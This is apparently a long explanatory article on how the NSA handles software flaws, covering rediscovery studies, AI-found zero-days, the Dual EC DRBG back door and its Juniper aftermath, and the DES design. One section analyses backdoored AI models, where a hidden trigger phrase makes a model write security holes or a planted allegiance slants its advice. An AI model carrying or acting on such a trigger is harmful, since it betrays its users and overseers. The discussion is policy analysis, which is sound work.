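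The NSA may have lost exclusive use of its tools even earlier. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese hacking group had been using variants of tools from the same NSA collection by March 2016, more than a year before the leak. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed them after observing an NSA attack. If so, the NSA exposed the tools by using them, without any leak or theft.

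### The Windows certificate flaw

On 14 January 2020 Microsoft patched another serious Windows flaw, CVE-2020-0601, and for the first time publicly credited the NSA with the discovery. The agency's Cybersecurity Directorate was then three and a half months old. Its chief, Anne Neuberger, spoke to reporters, and the NSA published an advisory urging users to install the patch.

The flaw affected certificates, the digital documents that computers use to check that a website or program comes from the organisation it names. Many certificates depend on elliptic-curve cryptography. The owner of such a certificate has a secret number *d* and a public key *Q = dG*, where *G* is an agreed starting point on a mathematical curve. Computing *d* from *Q* is infeasible when everyone uses the same *G*.

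Windows compared the public key in a certificate with the keys it trusted, but did not check the starting point. An attacker could take a trusted public key *Q* and also name *Q* as the starting point. The matching secret number would then be 1, because *Q = 1 × Q*. The attacker could then sign a malicious program that Windows would treat as coming from a trusted source. Outside researchers had working forgeries within about a day of the announcement.

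The disclosure was useful, but it is weak evidence that the NSA had changed its priorities since EternalBlue. The certificate flaw affected Windows 10 and recent server versions, which American military networks used heavily, and the mathematics was simple enough that a rival could have found the flaw. It was also less valuable for spying, because a forger still had to get a false program or website in front of the target, whereas EternalBlue gave direct control of the machine. The same criteria, applied in the same way, could therefore have led the NSA to keep the EternalBlue flaw and disclose the certificate flaw. The NSA also chose to publicise the certificate case, while the EternalBlue case became public through theft.

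### How often others find the same flaw

Any NOBUS judgement includes a guess about rediscovery. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often it happens.

For the RAND Corporation study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart obtained records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group that had collected them since 2002. They found that, in a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the flaws in such a stockpile. The flaws lasted an average of nearly seven years before someone disclosed or removed them.

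In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws in the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, the encryption software that had contained Heartbleed. They estimated that 15 to 20 percent of the flaws were found independently by two or more people within a year.

The studies looked at different kinds of flaw. Those in Ablon and Bogart's RAND study came from specialists who wanted flaws that would stay secret and had turned each one into a working exploit. Herr and his colleagues used records from projects where many researchers search the same code, often with the same tools and for a cash reward, so duplicate reports are common. The studies also counted rediscoveries differently. Ablon and Bogart could count a rediscovery only when it became public, so they missed any flaw that a foreign service had found and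 kept secret. Their figure therefore probably understates the rediscoveries that should worry the board most.

If the yearly chance *r* that somebody else finds a flaw stays constant and each year is independent, the chance that nobody else finds it in five years is (1 − *r*)⁵, and the chance that somebody does is 1 − (1 − *r*)⁵. The same reasoning gives the chance that outsiders find at least one of ten withheld flaws in a single year.

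| Study | Yearly rate | One flaw found within five years | At least one of ten found within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | 5.7% | 25% | 44% |
| Herr and colleagues, low estimate | 15% | 56% | 80% |
| Herr and colleagues, high estimate | 20% | 67% | 89% |

The assumption of a constant rediscovery rate is doubtful, particularly for the higher figures. Herr and his colleagues found that others rediscovered 13.9 percent of Android flaws within 60 days. At that pace the share would reach about 60 percent in a year, but it had levelled off at around 21 percent after 120 days. One reason is that people rediscover the easier flaws quickly, which leaves the harder ones. Another is that people stop looking for a flaw once it is patched. A withheld flaw gets no patch, so others can still find it for as long as the agency keeps it.

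Even the low rate is a concern for an agency that holds many flaws for many years. Neither study measured theft, which is how EternalBlue leaked.

### When AI systems find flaws in bulk

Both studies describe a period when finding a serious flaw took a skilled person days or weeks. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that reportedly found thousands of zero-days in testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). By comparison, the equities process disclosed 39 flaws in all of fiscal 2023.

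Google's researchers counted 5,045 newly disclosed flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Half of the flaws they attributed to AI let an attacker run programs on a remote computer, compared with 26 percent of the others. Attackers exploited one AI-found flaw within four days of its disclosure. But only 0.23 percent of the flaws disclosed in 2026 were seen in real attacks. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the file-transfer program curl, argued in The Straits Times' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say* that AI mostly finds exotic errors that are hard to exploit.

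Nobody has yet published a rediscovery rate for this period, but there is reason to expect a higher one, since two governments running similar models over the same code are likely to find many of the same errors. In a commentary for Federal News Network, *The AI arms race everyone's ignoring* (2026), the security company Xint said that its team had reproduced Mythos's findings in two widely used programs and found 12 more zero-days in the same code. Xint has an interest in this story, and a flaw is easier to find once somebody has announced it. Still, the claim weakens the case for a NOBUS judgement about any error that a model can find.

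The volume of flaws is also a problem for a board that reviews them one at a time. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the coming surge in flaws found by AI requires the government to change how it decides which ones to keep. It also reports that the NSA's own hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to disclose them, which suggests that the two sides of the agency do not always vote as outsiders expect.

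#### The clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of *Executive Order 14409*, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, ordered the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, in consultation with the NSA director and other officials. The clearinghouse was to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm that reported flaws were real, and help distribute patches. Companies could choose whether to take part.

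On 14 July the White House launched Gold Eagle, an AI-backed initiative to coordinate work on cybersecurity vulnerabilities. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) lists three bodies that run it: the Treasury, the Department of War and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps protect American networks. At the launch the administration did not specify which of them would manage daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

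In August CISA and the Treasury introduced the Gold Eagle software, which collects reports of AI-found flaws, removes duplicates and checks the rest. Reports that qualify then open a case on the platform CISA already uses to tell manufacturers about flaws, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). In Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), experts said the government had promised too much, though they thought the project could help organisations decide what to patch first.

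Trump's order does not mention the equities process, and how the two relate is unclear. The clearinghouse exists to get flaws repaired, so a report that passes through it should reach the manufacturer. The charter then counts the flaw as publicly known, and it no longer needs review. But the flaw remains usable until customers install a patch, and in June Xint estimated that under 1 percent of Mythos's discoveries had been fully patched. An intelligence officer who learned of a flaw through the clearinghouse could exploit it before it was patched without asking the board. The published rules do not appear to forbid this, but there is no public evidence that the NSA does it or that its hackers can see the reports.

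A collection of unrepaired flaws also attracts thieves, as the NSA learned when its EternalBlue exploit was stolen. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that concentrating cyber-threat data and AI model details in federal systems could make those systems a target.

Companies make many disclosure decisions before the government gets involved. OpenAI has a five-stage plan for flaws that its models find, based on its experience with the programming language PHP. Under the plan, the maintainers of the affected software decide who learns of a flaw first, according to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026). The government can hardly keep a flaw secret once a company has told the maintainers about it.

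#### The statement of 2 December 2026

The same change has reached cryptography, the NSA's speciality. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "the security of some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) noted that they did not identify the cryptography.

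On the same day, the NSA told owners and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. This encryption is designed to resist attacks by both ordinary computers and the quantum computers now in development. Eight large technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, supported the advice.

Anthropic had just published results found with unreleased models, including a method for attacking the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two post-quantum standards. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), the company said the method needs a quantum computer and beats older methods only for keys far larger than anyone uses. It still considered the two standards among the strongest available, but the result had lowered its long-term confidence in the type of mathematics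 they rely on.

There may be undisclosed work beyond these papers. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been "briefed on something" and could not yet give all the details, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. The government would hardly urge everyone to adopt the post-quantum standards if it had just learned of a practical way to break them, so any undisclosed work more probably concerns the older methods they replace.

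The agencies chose something close to the charter's middle options, warning everyone but withholding the details. This is reasonable when a repair takes years and the details would help attackers. But several companies already knew, so the agencies could not really have stayed silent, and the episode does not show what the NSA would do with a discovery of its own. The NSA could also still gain intelligence from a new attack after an upgrade. It warned that adversaries are storing encrypted messages to read later. If it has done the same, it can use the attack on old messages even after their senders have changed to better encryption.

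### Would a trigger in an AI model count?

The charter was written with ordinary software and equipment in mind. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system or its components that someone could exploit, or that could affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. A language model running on an agency's computers is a component of an information system, so a weakness in the model can fit this definition.

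The fixed trigger described earlier, a phrase that causes a model to write a security hole into a program, fits the definition well because anyone who knows the phrase can exploit it, and the damage to the program is a loss of integrity. The charter excludes the misuse of features that a product openly offers. That exclusion might cover a user who talks a model into breaking its own rules, but it does not cover a concealed trigger.

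A looser hidden allegiance is harder to classify. If a model gives slightly slanted advice whenever a certain politician's interests are at stake, no intruder has entered the system and no file has changed. One could argue that the advice has lost its integrity, or that the model is merely biased, which is not usually considered a security flaw. The charter has no guidance for choosing between these readings.

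Who planted the trigger may matter more than what form it takes. If an outsider planted it by tampering with the training data and the developer does not know, the trigger is newly discovered and not publicly known, so the NSA would have to submit it. If the developer planted it, the vendor is aware of it, and the charter defines a flaw known to the vendor as publicly known. Read literally, the charter would then not require the NSA to submit the trigger, even though no user of the model knew about it. The charter also leaves unclear whether a company is "aware" of a trigger when a single employee has acted alone.

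A trigger that the NSA planted itself would probably also fall outside the process, which covers flaws that the government discovers, not those it creates. The exemption for agreements with private partners could exclude other triggers, such as one that testers found while examining an unreleased model under a non-disclosure agreement.

Even a vote for disclosure might help users very little. Disclosure under the charter ordinarily means telling the vendor, which works when the vendor made an honest mistake and wants to fix it. But if the flaw is an allegiance planted in an AI model, the vendor may have planted it. The board could choose to inform the public instead, but the charter does not require it to. No public document shows whether the board has ever reviewed a flaw in an AI model.

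## How a weakness entered a public standard

The equities process covers flaws that the government finds, but the best-documented accusation against the NSA concerns a flaw that it may have built. The flaw is in Dual EC DRBG (Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator), a random number generator that NIST put into a standard in 2006. Its equations show that a secret key to it must exist, and the dispute is about whether the NSA kept that key.

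### Why encryption needs unpredictable numbers

When a browser connects to a bank's server, the two agree on a secret key and encrypt their messages with it. The encryption method is public, so the messages stay secret only if an eavesdropper cannot guess the key. Computers make these keys from random numbers. They also send some random numbers unencrypted as *nonces*, which are values used only once so that nobody can replay an old conversation.

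A computer collects a small amount of real randomness from physical events and expands it into a longer sequence of numbers with a pseudorandom number generator. The generator keeps a secret number, its *internal state*. At each request, it computes a new state from the old one, then an output from the new state. These steps are deterministic, so anyone who learns the state can calculate every later output. Designers use one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, to keep an eavesdropper who sees a nonce (a number used only once) from learning anything about the key that the same generator produces a moment later.

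### Points on a curve

Most generators protect their state with fast scrambling operations. Dual EC uses an elliptic curve, which is the set of points (*x*, *y*) that satisfy an equation of the form

*y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*

In cryptography the coordinates are whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as hours wrap around at twelve. A fixed rule adds any two points to give another point on the same curve. Adding *s* copies of a point *P* gives the multiple *sP*. A computer can do this quickly even when *s* has dozens of digits, but nobody knows a practical way to find *s* from *P* and *sP*. The same difficulty protects the certificate keys in the Windows case.

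Dual EC publishes two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on a curve called P-256, which has roughly 2²⁵⁶ points. Write *x*(*R*) for the first coordinate of a point *R*. The generator updates its state and produces its output as follows:

*sᵢ* = *x*(*sᵢ*₋₁*P*)

*rᵢ* = *x*(*sᵢQ*)

*P* moves the state forward and *Q* turns the state into an output. Each *rᵢ* is 256 bits long. The generator discards the first 16 bits and releases the other 240 (30 bytes).

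### The key hidden in the two points

Leaving aside the zero point, every point on this curve is a multiple of every other, so some number *d* satisfies *P* = *dQ*. An outsider who has only *P* and *Q* cannot feasibly calculate *d*. The person who makes the points can find it easily by choosing a secret number *e*, setting *Q* = *eP*, and computing *d* as the inverse of *e*.

Suppose that an eavesdropper knows *d* and sees the whole of *r*₁. The curve equation gives the matching *y*, so the eavesdropper has the point *R* = *s*₁*Q* without knowing *s*₁. Multiplying by *d* gives

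*dR* = *d*(*s*₁*Q*) = *s*₁(*dQ*) = *s*₁*P*

The first coordinate of *s*₁*P* is *s*₂, the generator's next state. From there the eavesdropper can compute every later output, though none of the earlier ones. (The equation actually allows two values of *y*, but both lead to the same *s*₂.)

As a small example, suppose the curve is *y*² = *x*³ + 2*x* + 2, with coordinates that wrap around at 17. Let *Q* = (5, 1) and *d* = 3, so that *P* = 3*Q* = (10, 6). If the state is 5, the generator releases *x*(5*Q*) = 9 and moves to the state *x*(5*P*) = 3. An eavesdropper who knows *d* and sees the 9 can work out that the point is (9, 1) or (9, 16). Multiplying either point by 3 gives a point whose first coordinate is 3, which is the new state. The eavesdropper can then predict the next output, *x*(3*Q*) = 10. Anyone could find *d* by trial on a curve this small, but nobody can on P-256.

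The 16 discarded bits offer little protection because the eavesdropper can try all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible values. About half give no point on the curve and can be ruled out immediately, and comparing the rest with later output identifies the right one. Each additional discarded bit would have doubled the work. If the designers had discarded half of every output, the eavesdropper would have faced 2¹²⁸ possibilities, far more than any computer could try.

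### The route into the standard

A committee of the American National Standards Institute, which coordinates industry standards in the United States, began work on random number generation in 1998. NIST and the NSA took part, and Dual EC entered the draft in 2003. John Kelsey, one of the two NIST employees credited with writing the eventual NIST standard, later confirmed that the NSA had provided the algorithm (Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*).

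The draft also reached the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In 2003 ISO was well advanced with its own standard, which did not contain Dual EC, and 19 of the 24 voting countries approved it. The American delegation objected to the whole document and sent a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC, with the same *P* and *Q*. ISO published a standard containing the algorithm in 2005. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) recounts this history using committee papers and records that journalists and campaigners obtained from NIST.

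Dual EC had few engineering merits and was thousands of times slower than its competitors. Its defenders said that it offered extra assurance in return, because its security rested on one well-studied mathematical problem. NIST was poorly equipped to check this claim. In an internal draft, Kelsey marked the passage on such generators as "the limit of my competence" and asked for someone else, perhaps "one of the NSA guys", to review it.

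In October 2004 Kelsey asked Don Johnson, an industry cryptographer who had presented the algorithm at a NIST workshop, where *Q* came from. Johnson replied that *Q* was in essence the public key for some random private key. That describes the construction *Q* = *eP*, in which whoever picks *e* also obtains *d*. He added that *Q* could also be generated another way, but that "NSA kyboshed this idea" and had not allowed him to discuss it publicly.

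The designers could instead have run a published phrase through a standard one-way function and used the result as the first coordinate of *Q*. Anyone could then have repeated the calculation and confirmed that nobody had chosen *Q* as a convenient multiple of *P*.

By January 2005 Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom had described the back door in a patent application, which covered ways to exploit it and ways to avoid it. According to Kelsey, Niels Ferguson, a cryptographer at Microsoft, reported it to the American committee the same year. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way", that it wanted existing devices using them to qualify for certification, and that other users could reasonably generate their own.

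NIST conceded almost everything. It added an appendix explaining how to generate new points but advised against doing so. It also kept a rule that products had to use the supplied points to pass its certification tests. A manufacturer that wanted a certificate for Dual EC therefore had to use the NSA's *Q*.

NIST also failed to act on a separate defect. In March 2006 the Norwegian mathematician Kristian Gjøsteen showed that the generator's output was measurably biased, and two Dutch researchers strengthened his result in May. The obvious remedy was to discard many more bits, which would also have closed the back door. The NSA said this fix was unnecessary, and NIST published the standard without it in June 2006.

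#### A change in March 2007

The first edition was inconvenient for anyone holding *d* because it let users mix fresh input, such as the time, into the state before each request. An eavesdropper who saw only 30 bytes could calculate *x*(*s*₁*P*), but the fresh input had by then put the generator in a different state. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* recounts that a revision of March 2007 changed this by advancing the state once more at the end of every request, before the fresh input arrived. The eavesdropper's calculation then gave a true state again, leaving only the fresh input to guess, which is often easy.

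NIST said the revision was meant to protect past outputs if a thief stole the current state. That is a legitimate aim, but Bernstein and his colleagues point out that a simpler and faster change would have achieved it without helping anyone exploit the back door. The revision could have been part of a plan to repair the back door, or an ordinary choice by a committee that had not thought about back doors.

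#### The public warning

In August 2007 Ferguson and his Microsoft colleague Dan Shumow presented the attack in a short talk at a large cryptography conference. Without accusing anyone, they said that whoever had generated the points might know *d*, but that they could not tell whether anyone did. In November the security writer Bruce Schneier advised readers of Wired not to use the algorithm under any circumstances. NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence that anyone held the secret numbers or ever would, and left Dual EC in the standard.

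### Why products contained it

Academic cryptographers had written off Dual EC by the end of 2007. Yet NIST's certification lists showed it in dozens of commercial software libraries, the ready-made code that programmers use to build secure products. It was only an option in most of them, but it was the default in BSAFE, a widely used library from the company RSA Security.

Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual EC the preferred or default generator in BSAFE. RSA denied that it had entered any contract to put a generator it knew to be flawed into its products. That denial concerns what the company knew and intended, and is compatible with a payment. The contract is not public, so the sum and terms rest on Reuters' sources.

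A default mattered only if the attack worked in practice. Web encryption usually exposes 28 consecutive bytes of random output, slightly less than one Dual EC block, and programs draw their random numbers in different orders. Checkoway, Niederhagen and colleagues tested how much this hindered an attacker in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (2014). They did not know the real *d*, so they substituted their own points in several libraries, recorded encrypted connections, and tried to break them. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, who took part in the work, give the worst-case times on a cluster of 16 processors.

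| Library and what the attacker has recorded | Guesses, at most | Time |
|---|---|---|
| RSA BSAFE, version in C | 65,536 | 2.4 seconds |
| RSA BSAFE, version in Java | 4.3 billion | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel, several connections | 4.3 billion | 63 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel, one connection | 17 billion | 3 hours |

With about 1,000 processors, most of these attacks would take less than a minute. An attacker could also store the traffic and decrypt it years later. The researchers examined OpenSSL too and found that the certified version failed its own self-test whenever someone selected Dual EC, so probably nobody ever used Dual EC there.

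RSA had also built an optional feature called Extended Random into BSAFE. It made each side of a web connection send more random data in the open, which cut the hardest part of the attack from about two billion steps to about 33,000. Margaret Salter, an NSA employee, co-wrote the proposal for it in 2008, and the Defense Department paid for the work. The proposal says that the department wanted longer random values for high-security use, but names no attack that they would prevent. Few connections used the feature. One survey of internet traffic found that about one connection in 77,000 requested it.

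### The disclosures and NIST's review

On 5 September 2013 The New York Times, ProPublica and The Guardian reported on documents from Edward Snowden about an NSA programme to influence commercial encryption products and standards. The Times wrote that classified memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered a fatal weakness in a 2006 NIST standard, one that two Microsoft cryptographers had discovered in 2007. Only Dual EC fits this description. The Times also reported that the NSA had privately described its work on the international standard as "a challenge in finesse".

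Within days, NIST told users to stop using the algorithm and reopened the standard for comment. In November it began a review of how it makes cryptographic standards. The Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, a group of outside advisers to NIST, then recruited seven experts to look into the matter and published their individual reports with its own in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014).

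The NIST staff who briefed the experts acknowledged that they had believed a back door was unlikely and that the Defense Department was already using the algorithm as written. They had asked whether they thought there was a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether a standard ought to contain an algorithm that could have one. Kelsey later listed other failings: the drafting group had played down outside criticism, Dual EC had a champion on the committee, and NIST had kept poor records. The poor records made it hard even for NIST to reconstruct what had happened.

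One of the seven, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, pointed to the 1989 agreement between NIST and the NSA, which was still in force while they wrote the standard. If the two agencies could not settle a disagreement within 60 days, either could take it to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and possibly to the president, and NIST could not act until it was resolved. Felten thought this might have amounted to a veto for the NSA. The 2010 version of the agreement dropped the provision. Nothing suggests that the NSA ever invoked it over Dual EC, and NIST did not try to refuse the algorithm, though it could have.

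The committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice for itself and reject it when necessary. NIST now requires documents to name NSA co-authors openly, whereas the 2006 standard mentioned them only in the acknowledgements. It will also consider algorithms from the NSA only after public analysis. Kelsey doubted that such rules would stop another Dual EC. He put more hope in independent expertise and a change of attitude among NIST's staff.

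NIST removed the algorithm in an April 2014 draft. It said it had acted on its own evaluation and the public's lack of confidence, according to Techdirt's *NIST Finally Removes NSA-Compromised Crypto Algorithm From Random Number Generator Recommendations* (2014). The final version followed in June 2015, almost eight years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk.

### How far the evidence goes

The number *d* provably exists, and anyone who has it can predict the generator's output. Experiments in 2014 showed that this is enough to read real encrypted connections. Neither the proof nor the experiments can show that anyone has the *d* for the NSA's points. The published points would look the same if the agency had made *Q* from a secret number and then destroyed that number.

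Documents and testimony also show that the NSA supplied the algorithm and the points, discouraged the one way of generating them that would have cleared the agency of suspicion, and learned of the back door before the standard was published. NIST staff confirm much of this, and their testimony is more credible because it embarrasses them.

The leaked material provides evidence of a motive, but it needs more caution. The newspapers described and quoted the memos, and reporters can misread technical papers. Officials may also exaggerate their successes in internal documents. According to Benton's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards*, a leaked document claims that the NSA "became the sole editor" of the NIST publication. NIST's records contradict this, since its employees edited the text and contributed two of the four generators in it. No published document states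 that the NSA kept *d* or used it. Felten, who had seen NIST's account as well as the press reports, judged it "highly likely" that the agency had created a trapdoor, which seems about right.

The agency has neither admitted this nor refuted it. Its fullest defence came in May 2014 from Richard "Dickie" George, who had been technical director of the Information Assurance Directorate while the standard was being written. George said that the NSA wanted Dual EC in the standard for its own use, that nobody else would choose something so slow and ugly, and that he had told the drafters to let other people put in any parameters they liked. But the certification rule required the parameters given in the standard. It is also hard to see why the agency would have paid RSA to make the algorithm a default if it expected nobody else to use it. George added that he had challenged critics to generate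 their own parameters and demonstrate the attack, and that no one had done it, but Checkoway and his colleagues had posted such a demonstration the month before.

George's account also indicates that the defensive directorate sponsored Dual EC, though it is unclear whether he and his staff knew of a retained key.

Michael Wertheimer, a former NSA director of research, conceded a little more in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in early 2015. He called it "regrettable" that the agency had not dropped its support once researchers found the potential trapdoor, but he did not say whether the agency had the key. In July 2015, Bernstein and his colleagues knew of no public comment from the NSA on the certification rule, its instruction to Johnson or the RSA payment.

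### Juniper

On 17 December 2015 the American network equipment maker Juniper Networks announced that it had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the software that runs its NetScreen devices. Organisations, including parts of the federal government, used these devices for virtual private networks (VPNs), encrypted links that carry private traffic across the internet. Juniper said that a knowledgeable attacker could decrypt that traffic. It released a repaired version of ScreenOS but explained very little else.

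Researchers compared the old software with the new and found that the repair changed only a few constants. One of them was *Q*.

In *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016), later revised as *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (2018), Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues then analyzed dozens of versions of ScreenOS. They traced the problem to October 2008, when Juniper added Dual EC to the product, a year after Shumow and Ferguson's warning. Juniper replaced the NSA's *Q* with its own and never explained how it had generated it.

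In 2013, after the Snowden disclosures, Juniper assured customers that they were safe because ScreenOS used its own *Q* and passed the output of Dual EC through a second, older generator before using it. That second step would have defeated the attack by hiding the raw Dual EC output from eavesdroppers. But the second generator never ran, and the laboratory that certified the product did not notice. The routine that called the second generator used a counter to track how many bytes it had produced. The Dual EC routine used the same counter and left it at its final value, so the calling routine skipped the second generator and returned the raw Dual EC output, which was in the same area of memory.

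The 2008 release contained other changes useful to an attacker. Earlier versions sent 20-byte nonces, too short for the attack, which needs at least about 26 bytes. The new version sent 32, though the researchers knew of no cryptographic benefit to the longer nonces. It also prepared nonces in advance, so the device usually generated a connection's public nonce before its secret key. Because the attack can predict only the random number generator's later output, this order let an eavesdropper break a connection using only that connection's traffic.

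To confirm this, the team bought a NetScreen device and installed a *Q* for which they knew *d*. They set up three kinds of VPN connection, recorded one of each, and decrypted all three. Some configurations would have resisted the attack, such as the older of the two connection protocols when both ends share a strong password.

As far as the researchers could tell, Juniper's own engineers made the 2008 changes. So many useful coincidences in one release are suspicious, but researchers cannot determine anyone's reasons from the software, and Juniper declined to answer questions about them.

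By the autumn of 2012, an intruder with access to Juniper's source code had replaced the company's *Q* with another point and altered the expected answer in a self-test so that it would still pass. Juniper shipped the new *Q* to its customers for more than three years. The change let whoever held the key to the new point read the traffic, and it locked out anyone who had held the key to the old one. A separate change, in place by April 2013, added a fixed password that gave full control of the device.

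Juniper's first repair restored the old *Q*, but somebody might hold the key to that one too. After the press reported the researchers' findings, Juniper promised to remove Dual EC altogether.

In 2018 the researchers could not say who the intruder was, or whether anyone had ever known the key to Juniper's original point. Bloomberg News reported in 2021 that the Pentagon had pressed Juniper to include Dual EC, and that people involved in the company's investigation linked the 2012 change to hackers working for the Chinese government. If the report is correct, a foreign service took over a mechanism that Juniper had installed at the request of the Pentagon, the department that includes the NSA.

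### What Juniper means for "nobody but us"

Mathematically, Dual EC is close to an ideal NOBUS weakness. A rival who fully understands it still cannot exploit it without *d*, and cannot calculate *d* without breaking elliptic-curve cryptography in general. If the NSA did plant the back door, its designers could have sincerely believed that it exposed Americans to no one but the agency.

The Juniper intruder got around that mathematics by replacing *Q* with a value that matched a different key. Believers in NOBUS had focused on keeping *d* secret, but anyone who could edit a constant in a manufacturer's files was also a danger.

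A defender of the NSA could argue that the Juniper case proves less than it seems to. Juniper had already set aside the agency's *Q*, and an intruder able to rewrite the company's source code could have planted a back door in any generator. The fixed password shows that this intruder was willing to plant something cruder. These points are fair, and Dual EC did not cause the break-in.

The intruder's work was much easier to hide because ScreenOS already contained a mechanism that could be used to decrypt traffic. An attacker adding one to a product that has none must normally rewrite a good deal of code, and a reviewer may question any altered line. The new *Q* looked as random as the old one, and no one without the key could distinguish the output of the altered devices from that of the originals. Neither Juniper nor its customers could have discovered the change by testing a device.

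Discussing the NIST standard in 2014, Felten had argued that the suspected trapdoors in NIST's standards also left users more vulnerable to criminals and foreign services. He therefore considered the case separate from the debate, which he found interesting, over trapdoors that only the NSA can open. Some officials argue that such trapdoors may benefit the country on balance. In the Juniper case, the vulnerable users included the federal government, whose traffic the NSA's defensive mission exists to protect.

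## Other cases of NSA influence over cryptography

Thirty years before Dual EC, the NSA advised on another public standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), and part of its advice made DES stronger.

### The Data Encryption Standard

The NSA advised IBM on the design of the Data Encryption Standard (DES) while the design was still changing. In the early 1970s a bank had asked IBM for a way to encrypt messages between cash machines and a central computer. IBM submitted its design to the National Bureau of Standards, which adopted it as DES in 1977 for unclassified federal data. Banks and companies around the world then adopted it too.

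DES encrypts 64-bit blocks with a 56-bit key in sixteen rounds. Each round mixes half of the block with part of the key and passes the result through eight substitution tables, called S-boxes, each of which takes in six bits and returns four. The S-boxes are the only nonlinear part of DES, so if they were badly chosen, an attacker could recover the key by solving simple equations.

The bureau published the whole DES algorithm, including its tables, but IBM and the NSA would not explain how they had chosen the tables. Many outsiders suspected a trapdoor. The Senate Intelligence Committee investigated and reported in 1978 that the NSA had not tampered with the design. It added that the NSA had certified that, to the best of its knowledge, DES had no statistical or mathematical weakness, but the public could not check either statement.

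#### The strengthened tables

From 1990 two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a technique called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target's own machine to encrypt pairs of messages, *m* and *m′*, with a chosen difference between them. Following one message through the rounds is hopeless, because unknown key bits *k* enter at every table. The difference between the two messages does not depend on the key:

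(*m* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*m′* ⊕ *k*) = *m* ⊕ *m′*

Here ⊕ compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. If a table turns a given input difference into a particular output difference unusually often, the attacker can predict how differences will move through the rounds. The attacker can then use pairs that follow the prediction to recover parts of the key.

DES resisted differential cryptanalysis surprisingly well. Biham and Shamir needed about 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, so the victim's machine would have to encrypt more than 1,000 terabytes for the attacker. They calculated that about two million messages would have been enough if the designers had filled DES's substitution tables at random.

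Coppersmith (1994), one of the designers, then explained why in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. IBM had known the technique by 1974 and had written rules for the tables to defeat it. A given input difference can arise from 32 pairs of inputs, and under one rule no more than eight of those pairs may produce the same output difference. A predicted output difference therefore occurs in one table with a probability of at most 1/4. If the tables behave independently, the predictions for *n* tables all hold with a probability of at most (1/4)ⁿ, which is below one in a million when *n* is ten. Other rules forced the attack to involve more tables.

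After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept these rules secret. Publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers, and Coppersmith says this would have weakened an American advantage over other countries. The secrecy served both of the agency's missions, since American banks got good tables and foreign governments learned nothing about the flaws in their own ciphers. Coppersmith was defending his own work, but anyone can test the published tables against his rules.

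The NSA's share of the credit is less clear. Coppersmith gives most of the credit to IBM and mentions only technical advice from the agency. Thomas Johnson credits the agency with more in the NSA's declassified history, *American Cryptology during the Cold War*, writing that it worked with IBM to strengthen the tables and to protect the algorithm against every attack except brute force (trying every key).

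#### The shortened key

Johnson also records that the NSA tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the work of a brute-force search. According to his history, the agency was divided over whether to help. A good commercial cipher might spread to foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists whose messages the NSA wanted to read. But the agency also had a reason to help, because it had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was intercepting the telephone calls of American officials and defence companies on a large scale.

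The length of the DES key was plain to everyone, unlike the quality of the tables. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University estimated that a $20 million machine with a million chips could find a key in about a day. Few organisations other than intelligence agencies could have justified the cost, and officials disputed the estimate.

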